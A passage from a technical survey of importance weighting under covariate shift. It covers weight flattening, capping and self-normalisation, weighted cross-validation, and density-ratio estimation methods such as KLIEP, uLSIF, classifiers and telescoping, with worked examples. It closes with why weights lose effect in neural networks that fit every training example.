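Since a few large weights cause most of the noise, several methods shrink them and accept some bias in return. One method replaces w(x) with w(x)^λ for some λ between 0 and 1. For the two bell curves, these weights correspond, up to a constant, to a target with mean λm instead of m, and the second moment falls from exp(m²) to exp(λ²m²). With m = 3 and λ = ½, training optimises for inputs centred at 1.5, and 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 1,050 instead of 1. If the model is misspecified, this adds a bias that more data does not remove. In the example with the line, the fit is the same for every positive λ, because weights of 0 and 2 become 0 and 2^λ.

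Truncation, also called clipping or capping, replaces w(x) with min(w(x), c) for some threshold c. This underweights the loss where w(x) exceeds c. For losses between 0 and 1, the resulting bias is at most E_S[max(w − c, 0)], the share of the target distribution that the capped weights leave out. The table compares truncation and flattening for bell curves with means 0 and 3. The last column is 10,000 divided by the second moment of each set of weights, after rescaling the set to average 1.

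| Weights | Mean input after weighting | Worth of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 |
| w^½ | 1.5 | about 1,050 |
| w capped at 10 | 2.0 | about 630 |
| w capped at 100 | 2.4 | about 170 |
| w | 3 | about 1 |

Raising the threshold c with the sample size n can make the bias vanish. The bias is at most E_S[w²]/c, and the term for the largest weight in the bound of Cortes and colleagues is proportional to c/n, so if c grows like √n, both shrink like 1/√n. The estimate for a single function then converges at the usual rate even when w is unbounded, provided the second moment of w is finite. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) uses truncated weights for kernel methods in this setting, as Ma and colleagues did for kernel ridge regression. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026)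 notes that much of the existing theory assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

In the two-dimensional experiment with σ_S = 0.75σ_T, capping the weights made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of them, and then it made the classifier worse. Cortes and colleagues expect capping to help less when the large weights are accurate than when they come from errors in estimating w. They got better results by sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups, and giving every example its group's average weight. Using one group is the same as unweighted training, and using one example per group is the same as full weighting. With the number of groups chosen by cross-validation, this method converged faster than full weighting.

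Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of losses by Σwᵢ instead of n, so the estimate always lies between the smallest and largest loss in the sample. With plain weights, the estimate can fall outside that range. If the means of the two bell curves differ by 6, the average weight in a sample of 10,000 is usually around 0.02 instead of 1, so the estimated probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to about 0.02. Normalising makes them add up to 1, but one or two examples then determine the estimate.

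The self-normalised estimate is biased because it is a ratio of two random quantities. Elvira and colleagues note that the bias typically shrinks like 1/n, faster than the random error, which shrinks like 1/√n. The bias is therefore negligible by comparison in large samples, but it may not be in small ones. For a quantity whose absolute value never exceeds B, *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) bounds the mean squared error by 4B²·E_S[w²]/n. This bound is informative only if n exceeds E_S[w²], because the squared error cannot exceed 4B² anyway.

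Self-normalisation introduces bias but can reduce the variance, sometimes below that of an unweighted sample from the target, according to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024). In the earlier example of two hospitals, the weights were 0.625 for patients under 65 and 2.5 for older ones. The second moment of the weights is 1.56, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 640 for 1,000 patients. For estimating the model's error rate at the second hospital, the effective sample size is only about 440 with plain weights and about 490 with self-normalised ones. Both are below 640 because the errors are concentrated among the older patients, who have the large weights.

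Self-normalisation matters more for estimating a loss than for training. Dividing by Σwᵢ rescales the loss of every candidate θ by the same factor, so the same θ still minimises it. But if training includes a penalty, rescaling the loss changes the penalty's relative strength.

A penalty on complexity stabilises weighted training by limiting how far a few heavily weighted examples can pull the fit, but it also biases the fit towards simpler functions. In the example with the line, adding one-twelfth of the squared slope to the weighted loss cuts the slope from 3 to 1.5, even with unlimited data. The penalty must therefore weaken as the amount of data grows.

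Another way to estimate an average over the target distribution is to fit a model first and weight only its errors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm For Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, fit the unknown function on source data, then use density ratios to correct the estimate. Because estimated ratios can be unstable, they also give a truncated version with double robustness, which protects the estimate when either the fitted function or the ratio, but not both, is inaccurate.

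### Choosing how strongly to weight

The best λ depends on the noise, the amount of data and the degree of misspecification, so it has to be chosen from the data, usually by cross-validation. This method splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, measures the loss on the part left out, and averages the results over all the parts. Under covariate shift, the average estimates the source loss instead of the target loss, because the held-out examples come from the source. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying each held-out loss by w(x). The held-out losses keep their full weights even when training uses w^λ, because they are used to estimate the target loss.

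Their proof applies the weighting identity to one held-out example at a time. Let f₋ⱼ be the function trained on every example except (xⱼ, yⱼ). Since the held-out example is independent of f₋ⱼ, the function can be treated as fixed, and the identity gives

E[w(xⱼ) loss(f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ)] = E[E_T[loss(f₋ⱼ(x), y)]].

The right-hand side is the expected target loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples. Averaging over j leaves it unchanged, so the estimate is unbiased for training on n − 1 examples rather than n. The argument works for any loss, model or training method. But as Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge, an unbiased estimate can still be noisy enough to lead to a poor choice of λ.

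They tested the method by fitting a line to the sinc function, a wave that fades away from its peak at zero. The source inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Each of 1,000 trials had 150 training examples, with λ chosen from 0, 0.1, …, 1. The second moment here is about 15, so under full weighting the 150 examples are worth only about ten. The average test errors were:

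- 0.069 with the best λ for each trial, chosen using the test error;
- 0.077 with λ chosen by weighted cross-validation;
- 0.356 with λ chosen by ordinary cross-validation.

Noise in the test outputs accounts for 0.0625 of each figure. Ordinary cross-validation did badly because it favours the line that best fits the source, and that line is far off at x = 2. In a classification test with 500 training examples, the corresponding error rates were 9.0%, 10.8% and 13.2%. Estimating the densities instead of using the true ones made the results only slightly worse.

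The gains were smaller on real data. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 datasets of brain signals from five people, recorded for a brain-computer interface, which turns signals from the scalp into commands. The signals change between recording sessions, so they trained a linear classifier on one session and used a later session as the target. They estimated the target density from unlabelled signals in the first half of the later session and tested the classifier on the second half. Weighted training, with λ chosen by weighted cross-validation, did better than unweighted training on five datasets, worse on one, and equally well on eight. The largest improvement cut the error rate from 22.5% to 17.5%. On the one dataset where weighting did worse, the error rate rose from 9.3% to 10.0%.

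This is weak evidence of a practical benefit. The test sets contained between 30 and 126 examples, and each of the five improvements amounts to fewer than three examples. Part of the difficulty was choosing λ, since the best λ in hindsight would have beaten the unweighted classifier on eight datasets. Within each person's data, weighting tended to help more when the estimated KL divergence between sessions was larger. But on the dataset with the largest divergence, cross-validation chose λ = 0, so there was no improvement.

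Model averaging, the 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, combines fits with different λ instead of choosing one. Two penalties determine how much each fit contributes. One is for predictions on target inputs that differ from those of the fully weighted fit, which has little bias but is noisy. The other is for noise, so it favours weaker weighting. If the model is correctly specified and the noise penalty grows suitably with the sample size, almost all of the contribution eventually goes to fits with λ at or near 0. The theory covers squared error and linear models with a fixed number of parameters, and assumes a bounded density ratio.

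Zhang and colleagues tried the method on US birth records, predicting birth weight from facts about the mother and the pregnancy. They drew small training samples from 2016 and tested on 2024, repeating the experiment 1,000 times for each sample size. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, averaged over all repetitions, in units of 0.001 kg².

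| Method | 50 training examples | 200 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model averaging | 10.3 | 0.51 |
| λ chosen by weighted cross-validation | 11.0 | 0.70 |
| No weighting | 11.2 | 0.88 |
| Full weighting | 14.2 | 0.99 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size tested, from 50 to 200, and capping the largest tenth of the weights barely helped. Averaging did best at every size, but the differences were small. With 200 examples, averaging reduced the squared error by less than 0.0004 kg² compared with no weighting. For scale, a prediction that is wrong by 0.4 kg has a squared error of 0.16 kg².

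## Estimating the density ratio from samples

Practitioners rarely know either input density. They usually have n_S labelled source examples and n_T unlabelled target inputs. The ratio w(x) depends only on the two input distributions, so estimating it doesn't require labels, and any unlabelled source inputs help as well. Training uses the weights only at the source inputs.

### Dividing two estimated densities

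Estimating p_T and p_S separately and then dividing works only where sample points lie close together, which becomes rare as the number of inputs grows. Kernel density estimation, for example, places a small bell curve on each sample point and averages the curves, so it needs nearby points to be accurate. If a single input is uniform on [0,1], an interval of length 0.2 contains about a fifth of the sample. With ten such independent inputs, a cube of side 0.2 contains about one point in ten million, so a sample of 10,000 will almost always leave it empty.

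Division then magnifies the errors. Suppose the target density at some input is 0.05 and the source density is 0.01, so the weight w is 5. Underestimating the target density by 0.005 lowers the weight to 4.5, but underestimating the source density by the same amount doubles it to 10. Large weights tend to occur where the source density is small, so the examples with the most influence tend to have the least reliable weights.

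The ratio can also be much simpler than the densities. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) drew source inputs from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and shifted the target by 1 along a single coordinate, x₁. The ratio is exp(x₁ − ½) for every d, but estimating each density separately means estimating two functions of d variables. With 100 source and 1,000 target inputs, the error of kernel density estimation rose sharply as d increased from 1 to 20. Methods that estimate the ratio directly tended to have smaller errors with suitable settings.

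### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006, looks for weights that make the source sample resemble the target sample on average. Let Φ(x) be a long, possibly infinite, list of features of x. The method chooses one weight βᵢ for each source input xᵢ to minimise

‖(1/n_S) Σᵢ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_T) Σⱼ Φ(x′ⱼ)‖²,

where the x′ⱼ are the target inputs. The constraints are that every weight lies between 0 and some limit B and that the average weight is within ε of 1.

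In the two-hospital example, suppose the only features are indicators for "under 65" and "65 or older". The source shares are 80% and 20%, and the target shares are 50% each. Matching the averages requires 0.8β = 0.5 for younger patients and 0.2β = 0.5 for older ones, which gives the true weights, 0.625 and 2.5. With continuous inputs, the features Φ come from a kernel K(x, x′). The kernel measures how similar two inputs are and equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). Expanding the squared difference between the averages leaves only kernel values, so we never need to compute the features themselves. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), with width σ.

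The method produces weights only for the source inputs, not a function that can weight new ones. This makes σ hard to choose, because cross-validation scores an estimate on inputs left out of the fit. Weighted cross-validation of the final predictor doesn't help either, because it needs fixed weights to begin with. Users often set σ to the median distance between samples, but Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, found no strong justification for this rule.

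### KLIEP and least-squares fitting

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) fits a function instead. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues model the ratio as ŵ(x) = Σ α_ℓ φ_ℓ(x), where each φ_ℓ is a Gaussian kernel centred on a target input. They use at most 100 kernels and centre them on target inputs because the ratio tends to be large where target inputs are common, and so needs more detail there.

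If ŵ is accurate, ŵ(x)p_S(x) is close to p_T(x). KLIEP therefore minimises the KL divergence between them:

KL(p_T ‖ ŵp_S) = E_T[log(p_T(x)/p_S(x))] − E_T[log ŵ(x)].

Only the last term depends on ŵ, so the method maximises the average of log ŵ over the target inputs. Making ŵ larger everywhere would raise this average without limit, so the method also requires ŵ to average 1 over the source inputs. The coefficients α_ℓ must not be negative. For the two hospitals, with weights a for younger patients and b for older ones, the method maximises ½ log a + ½ log b subject to 0.8a + 0.2b = 1. The solution is again a = 0.625 and b = 2.5.

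Because the output is a function, cross-validation can choose σ by comparing the average of log ŵ on held-out target inputs, which are often plentiful. The optimisation is slow because the logarithm makes it iterative. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) proves that KLIEP converges, but assumes that the true ratio lies between two positive constants, which is false for the ratio of two shifted bell curves.

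Least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF, uses the same kind of model but minimises the squared error of the weights, averaged over the source:

½E_S[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²] = ½E_S[ŵ(x)²] − E_S[ŵ(x)w(x)] + ½E_S[w(x)²].

The unknown w appears in the middle term, but the weighting identity turns E_S[ŵ(x)w(x)] into E_T[ŵ(x)], which we can estimate from the target inputs. The last term does not depend on ŵ, so we can drop it. We then minimise ½E_S[ŵ²] − E_T[ŵ] plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, again requiring the coefficients to be non-negative. Kanamori and colleagues can trace the solution efficiently as the strength of the penalty changes, but they found that numerical errors build up.

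Their practical alternative, unconstrained LSIF or uLSIF, drops the requirement that the coefficients be non-negative and penalises their squares. The solution then comes from one system of linear equations,

α = (Ĥ + λI)⁻¹ ĥ,

followed by setting any negative coefficients to zero. Here Ĥ contains the averages of φ_ℓ(x)φ_k(x) over the source inputs, ĥ contains the averages of φ_ℓ(x) over the target inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score for leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one source and one target input at a time, also has an exact formula, so trying many settings is cheap. One weakness is that the penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero and nothing forces the weights to average 1.

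Both versions depend heavily on the width σ. Kanamori and colleagues tried them on the source and target distributions from the earlier sinc function experiment. A width of 0.1 gave an estimate with spurious peaks, and a width of 1 smoothed away the true peak. Cross-validation chose 0.4 for LSIF and 0.3 for uLSIF, and both estimates then followed the true ratio reasonably well.

### Telling source from target with a classifier

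A classifier that predicts whether an input came from the source or the target also gives an estimate of the ratio. Pool the two samples, and let P(x) be the probability that a pooled input at x came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

P(x) = n_T p_T(x) / (n_T p_T(x) + n_S p_S(x)).

Dividing P(x) by 1 − P(x) cancels the denominator and leaves (n_T/n_S) w(x), so

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) · P(x)/(1 − P(x)).

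With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If there are ten times as many target inputs as source inputs, the same probability gives a weight of 0.9.

The classifier minimizes an ordinary classification loss, usually the log loss of logistic regression, and the only constraint is that P(x) lies between 0 and 1. Any classifier that outputs probabilities works, and standard cross-validation can tune it. If both distributions are normal with the same variance, log w(x) is linear in x, so logistic regression is correctly specified.

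A highly accurate classifier can still give poor weights, because the weights depend on the exact probabilities. The table shows the effect of overestimating the probability by 0.01 when the sample sizes are equal.

| True probability | True weight | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 99 |

Training does little to prevent the larger errors. Estimating 0.99 when the true probability is 0.98 doubles the weight but raises the expected log loss at that input by only 0.004. When the true probability is 0.5, an estimate of 0.67 also doubles the weight, but it raises the expected log loss by 0.059, about fifteen times as much.

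### A comparison on benchmark data

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared KLIEP with three alternatives on nine datasets with 7 to 21 inputs. They created covariate shift by making examples with larger values of one randomly chosen input more likely to be selected for the test set. They did 100 runs per dataset, each with 100 labelled training examples and 500 test inputs. They then trained a kernel model on the weighted training examples. The table gives the average test error relative to training without weights.

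| Source of the weights | Average error | Datasets with lower error than no weighting |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1.00 | – |
| KLIEP | 0.94 | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel mean matching, σ = 0.3 | 0.98 | 6 of 9 |
| Kernel mean matching, σ = 1 | 1.20 | 4 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | 1.06 | 5 of 9 |
| Two kernel density estimates | 1.07 | 2 of 9 |

Poorly estimated weights often gave worse results than no weights, and the results for kernel mean matching depended strongly on a setting that users cannot choose by cross-validation. However, the shift was mild. With inputs scaled to [0,1], the researchers kept a candidate test example with probability min(1, 4x²), where x is the chosen input. If x is spread evenly, no true weight exceeds 1.5, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the methods perform with large weights. It also predates uLSIF, which Kanamori and colleagues later found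 to be about as accurate as the best existing method and faster to compute.

Direct estimation is still difficult with many inputs. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that KLIEP and uLSIF captured the shape of the ratio with two inputs but deteriorated badly with ten. With b basis functions and d inputs, the approximation error is of order b^(−s/d), where s measures the smoothness of the ratio. For s = 2, an error of 0.1 requires about 10 functions with two inputs and 100,000 with ten, and adding functions makes the estimate noisier.

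Wang and colleagues instead build the ratio as a product of one-dimensional functions, each applied to a different weighted sum of the inputs. This works well when a few such sums capture how the distributions differ. In the example with the ratio exp(x₁ − ½), one sum is enough.

### When the distributions barely overlap

A classifier can separate two distant distributions almost perfectly and still give a poor estimate of their ratio. Suppose the source and target are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 10, with equal sample sizes. The true ratio is exp(10x − 50). Classifiers based on this ratio and on exp(5x − 25) both switch from source to target at x = 5. Both are almost always right, and their expected log losses differ by only about a millionth. But a source input at 4 should have about 22,000 times the weight of one at 3, and the second classifier gives it only about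 148 times the weight. If the samples do not overlap, logistic regression without a penalty keeps making the switch steeper, so the estimated ratio does not converge.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, it appeared once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is only a rough guide, since one of their examples of the problem has a divergence of about 13 nats. That example compares normal distributions with standard deviations of 10⁻⁶ and 1. They fitted a correctly specified one-parameter model to 10,000 samples, and the estimate was still far from the truth. Reducing the error by a fixed amount required multiplying the sample size. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates the cause with normal distributions in ten dimensions,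 where the logistic loss becomes flatter around its minimum as the distributions move apart.

Telescoping estimation replaces the hard comparison with several easier ones. It builds intermediate distributions p₁, …, p_{m−1} between the source p₀ and the target p_m, and uses the identity

p_m(x)/p₀(x) = [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] · [p₂(x)/p₁(x)] · … · [p_m(x)/p_{m−1}(x)].

Rhodes and colleagues create samples from an intermediate distribution by pairing source and target inputs at random and mixing each pair as √(1 − a²) x_S + a x_T, with a between 0 and 1. A classifier then estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbouring distributions, and multiplying these ratios gives the estimate of w. For the two bell curves ten units apart, taking a = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 produces bell curves centred at 1, 2, …, 9. Neighbours are one unit apart, with a divergence of 0.5 nats instead of 50. The ratio between the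 curves centred at k and k − 1 is exp(x − k + ½), and the product of all ten ratios is exp(10x − 50), the ratio between the original two curves.

In the problem with standard deviations of 10⁻⁶ and 1, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In another test, it accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats between distributions of 320 variables, while single-ratio estimates became severely inaccurate above 20 nats. Each classifier trains on samples from its own pair of distributions, but the product uses all of them at the same x, which is itself a covariate shift. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this harmful in their experiments, perhaps because the classifiers shared most of their parameters, but they thought it needed more study.

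Score-based methods take the number of intermediate distributions to infinity. With p_t moving smoothly from the source at t = 0 to the target at t = 1,

log w(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt.

The integrand, called the time score, is the rate at which the log density at x changes along the path. For the two bell curves, p_t is centred at 10t, the time score is 10(x − 10t), and the integral is again 10x − 50. A neural network has to learn the time score from samples, because the intermediate densities have no known formula.

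Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, made this training faster. Once they fix the endpoint of a path, the intermediate distribution is normal, so its time score has an exact formula. The time score they want at x is the average of these scores over the endpoints that could have led to x, and a network can learn it by least squares. On images of handwritten digits, a training step took 58 milliseconds, compared with 347 for the earlier score-based method, and the fit was slightly better. One of the two distributions in that test was a known normal distribution, so it tested image modelling rather than correction for covariate shift.

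Using the trained network can also be slow, because computing the integral requires evaluating the network at many values of t. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, write the time score as a sum of terms h_k(x)g_k(t), where the functions g_k have known integrals. A single evaluation of the network then gives every h_k(x), and a weighted sum replaces the integral. Inference was up to 68 times as fast as with methods that evaluate the network 75 times. Their theory assumes that the densities along the path never fall below some C > 0 and never change faster than some rate D. These assumptions keep log w(x) between −D/C and D/C, so the theory does not cover unbounded ratios.

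When the source and target distributions are far apart, estimating the density ratio more accurately does not make importance weighting practical, because one or two source examples would dominate training even with the exact weights.

### Relative density ratios

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, avoid very large weights by estimating a different quantity. They compare the target with a mixture of the two distributions instead of with the source alone:

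r_α(x) = p_T(x) / (αp_T(x) + (1 − α)p_S(x)) = w(x) / (αw(x) + 1 − α).

With α = 0, the relative ratio is the ordinary ratio. For any larger α, it cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the limit is 10, so a weight of 9 becomes 5 and a weight of 99 becomes 9.2. The relative ratio is also smoother than the ordinary one, so flexible methods need less data to estimate it. Least-squares fitting still works, with the squared term averaged over the mixture instead of the source.

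However, training with relative ratios does not optimise for the target, even with unlimited data. For the two hospitals, α = ½ changes the weights from 0.625 and 2.5 to about 0.77 and 1.43. Patients aged 65 or older then have 32% of the total weight, compared with 20% of the source and 50% of the target. Like flattening or capping the weights, this adds bias but improves stability.

### Convergence when the ratio is unbounded

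Unbounded ratios cause practical problems as well as gaps in the theory. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) tested whether estimators could identify which features a ratio depends on. When the ratio was unbounded, the standard estimator often failed even with large samples, possibly because of extreme data points from the tails. A weighted version succeeded whether or not the ratio was bounded.

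*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* uses the relative ratio as a stepping stone. The method estimates r_α with kernels, caps the estimate just below 1/α, and then converts it back to an ordinary ratio with

w(x) = (1 − α)r_α(x) / (1 − αr_α(x)).

The cap is necessary because small errors in a relative ratio near its maximum become large errors in the weight, as happens with a classifier's probabilities near 1. With α = ½, a relative ratio of 1.8 corresponds to a weight of 9, and 1.9 corresponds to 19. For equal sample sizes, the relative ratio with α = ½ is exactly twice the classifier's probability P(x).

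The convergence proof assumes that the inputs lie in a compact space, that r_α is smooth enough to belong to the kernel's family of functions, and that E_S[w(x)^m] is finite for some m above 2. With n unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the root-mean-square error of the weights over the source then shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−(1 − 4/m)·ι/(2ι + 1)),

up to constants, where ι ≥ ½ measures the smoothness of r_α. The guarantee is empty unless m is above 4, since otherwise the exponent is not negative. For ι = 1, halving the error bound takes 64 times as much data if m = 8, and close to 8 times as much if every moment of the weights is finite.

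*Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) studies the error at a single input x, assuming that the ratio is smooth and bounded near x. If the ratio has smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives), x has d dimensions and both samples have size n, the squared error shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β + d)), and no method has a better worst-case rate. For β = 2, halving the error (quartering the squared error) takes about 5.7 times as much data in one dimension and 128 times as much in ten. The proof of optimality uses the known limit for estimating a single density. Estimating the ratio directly is therefore no easier in the worst case than estimating a density, and it helps mainly when the ratio is simpler than the densities.

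### How errors in the ratio reach the predictor

For a fixed predictor f, the error in its estimated target loss has a simple form. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* derives it by subtracting the average loss under the estimated weights from the average under the true ones:

E_T[loss] − E_S[ŵ(x) loss] = E_S[(w(x) − ŵ(x)) loss].

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the absolute value of this is at most E_S[|w(x) − ŵ(x)|]. Suppose the estimated weight for older patients in the two-hospital example is 2 instead of 2.5. The estimated error rate at the second hospital is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2 × 20% = 10.5% instead of 12.5%. More labelled patients from the first hospital would make this estimate more precise but not move it towards 12.5%.

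If the model is correctly specified, training converges to the same solution under any positive weights, so errors in the estimated ratio ŵ affect only the variance of the fit. A misspecified model converges to the best fit for a distribution proportional to ŵ(x)p_S(x), which differs from the target distribution unless ŵ is proportional to the true ratio w.

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* also analyses how error in the estimated ratio affects a kernel regression. The regression converges at nearly the best possible rate, for every level of smoothness of the true function that the theory covers, if all moments of the weights are finite and the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution grows at least as fast as N^(1 + 1/(2ι)), where N is the number of labelled examples. For N = 1,000, that expression is about 32,000 if ι = 1 and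 a million if ι = ½.

This result requires the true function to belong to the kernel's family. In that case, well-tuned unweighted regression is already nearly optimal if the ratio is bounded. The paper leaves the misspecified case for future work.

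## What weighting achieves in neural networks and on real datasets

Weighting improved the straight-line fits in earlier examples because a line cannot fit every region at once. A large neural network can often fit every training example, so weighting may have little effect on the classifier it learns.

### Why a network can ignore its weights

A linear classifier predicts the positive class when θ·x > 0. With labels y of 1 or −1, the margin of an example is y(θ·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is roughly exp(−margin) when the margin is large. The data are called separable if some θ classifies every training example correctly, and making such a θ longer always lowers the loss. Gradient descent on separable data therefore lengthens θ without limit, but the decision boundary depends only on the direction of θ.

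Let R be the length of θ and mᵢ the margin of example i when θ is rescaled to length 1. An example with weight wᵢ then contributes about

wᵢ exp(−R mᵢ) = exp(−R(mᵢ − (log wᵢ)/R)).

So a weight acts like reducing the example's margin by (log wᵢ)/R. For a weight of 256, the reduction is 0.55 when R = 10 and 0.0055 when R = 1,000. As R grows, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss whatever their weights, and the boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) explains this by noting that a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating an example, and repeated points do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

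The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade during training. Suppose a classifier predicts positive when ax + b > 0, and the data are one negative example at x = −1 with weight 1 and one positive example at x = 1 with weight 256. Without weights, the boundary is at x = 0. Suppose the loss is exp(−margin) and training takes very small gradient steps from a = b = 0, and let t be the number of steps times their size. The weighted boundary is then at x = −0.34 when t = 100, −0.22 when t = 10,000 and −0.16 when t = 1,000,000.

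Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, the direction of θ converges to the maximum-margin direction under any fixed weights between 1/M and M. The theorem therefore covers bounded density ratios as well as class weights. The distance between the two directions shrinks like 1/log t, and the weights affect only the constant factor, which is smaller if they emphasise the examples nearest the boundary. If no linear boundary separates the data, the weights do affect the limit, because some examples must stay misclassified. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), later work extended the separable result to weights that change during training, provided they converge.

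### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Byrd and Lipton (2019) first demonstrated the effect in realistic networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and tracked the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. This share depended strongly on the weights early in training, but by the end it showed no clear relation to them for most ratios.

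The differently weighted networks also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each label in the first group was a majority vote over nine runs, which raises the agreement, but changing the weights clearly did not change the predictions much. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect of weighting also faded in a smaller replication.

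Byrd and Lipton then varied the training method:

- **L2 regularisation**, a penalty on the squared parameters, restored some of the effect. It stops R from growing indefinitely, so the term (log w)/R does not vanish.
- **Dropout**, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not restore it. Dropout does not penalise large parameters.
- **Early stopping** preserved the effect, because the weights had not yet faded.
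- **Subsampling**, which removes examples from one class instead of reducing their weight, clearly changed the predictions. Removing examples can change which ones lie nearest the boundary.

The importance weights also kept some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation, and they could not identify the mechanism. With L2 regularisation, the influence of these weights depends on the strength of the penalty. This is a practical problem because the theory of importance weighting does not give the right strength.

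These experiments are only indirect evidence about covariate shift, because the weights depended on the class and not on the input. The difference matters when labels are noisy. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, so about 5% of dog images were labelled "cat". With a weight of 256 on cats, the best prediction under the weighted loss is "cat" for every image, since 0.05 × 256 is far more than 0.95. The networks could still fit all the training labels, and the weights again had little effect, so the networks ended far from the best solution for the weighted problem. A density ratio multiplies the loss for "cat" and "dog" equally at a given image, so it does not change the best prediction there. It is therefore less harmful if density-ratio weights have little effect, provided the network approximates the true relation well across the target distribution.

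### Restoring the effect of the weights

Wang and colleagues attributed the fading of the weights' influence to the exponential tail of the cross-entropy loss, and proposed a loss that falls like 1/margin^α for large margins. Each example then contributes wᵢ/(R mᵢ)^α to the loss. Since R scales every term equally, the weights' influence does not fade as θ grows longer. With α = 1 in the two-point example, gradient descent moves the boundary towards −0.73 instead of 0, and the ratio of the two margins approaches the cube root of 256, about 6.3.

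In a problem with two clusters of points and τ times as many positive as negative examples, they proved that the new method has low error on balanced test data when the negative examples have a weight of about τ³. The usual importance weight would be τ, and the cube root explains the difference. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe enough, while the new method's error can approach zero as the problem grows.

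They tested the loss on 5,000 cats and 500 dogs from CIFAR-10, and on a small set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour was correlated with sex. In both cases, they trained the networks to fit every example. The new loss with weights beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. Raising the weights to a power above 1 increased the gain, although such weights no longer give an unbiased estimate of the target loss. With early stopping, ordinary cross-entropy also benefited from weights, and the new loss had a smaller advantage. On the cats and dogs, a thoroughly tuned rival loss beat the new one by 2 points.

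Early stopping works because weights change the order in which a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others. Without weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40, separated common from rare by step 150, and began to separate the two rare classes only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In their simplified model of the network, both versions eventually reach the same solution.

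Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a large network, which leaves too few adjustable parameters to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights remain effective in this setting but need to be larger than usual. Let π be the share of the rarer class, r the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of retraining examples. For normally distributed classes and squared loss, the weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates is

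r + (r − 1)·δ/(2π − δ).

If π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight is 7 instead of the usual 4. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight equalises the error rates. In tests on photographs, the best weight also grew as retraining data became scarcer.

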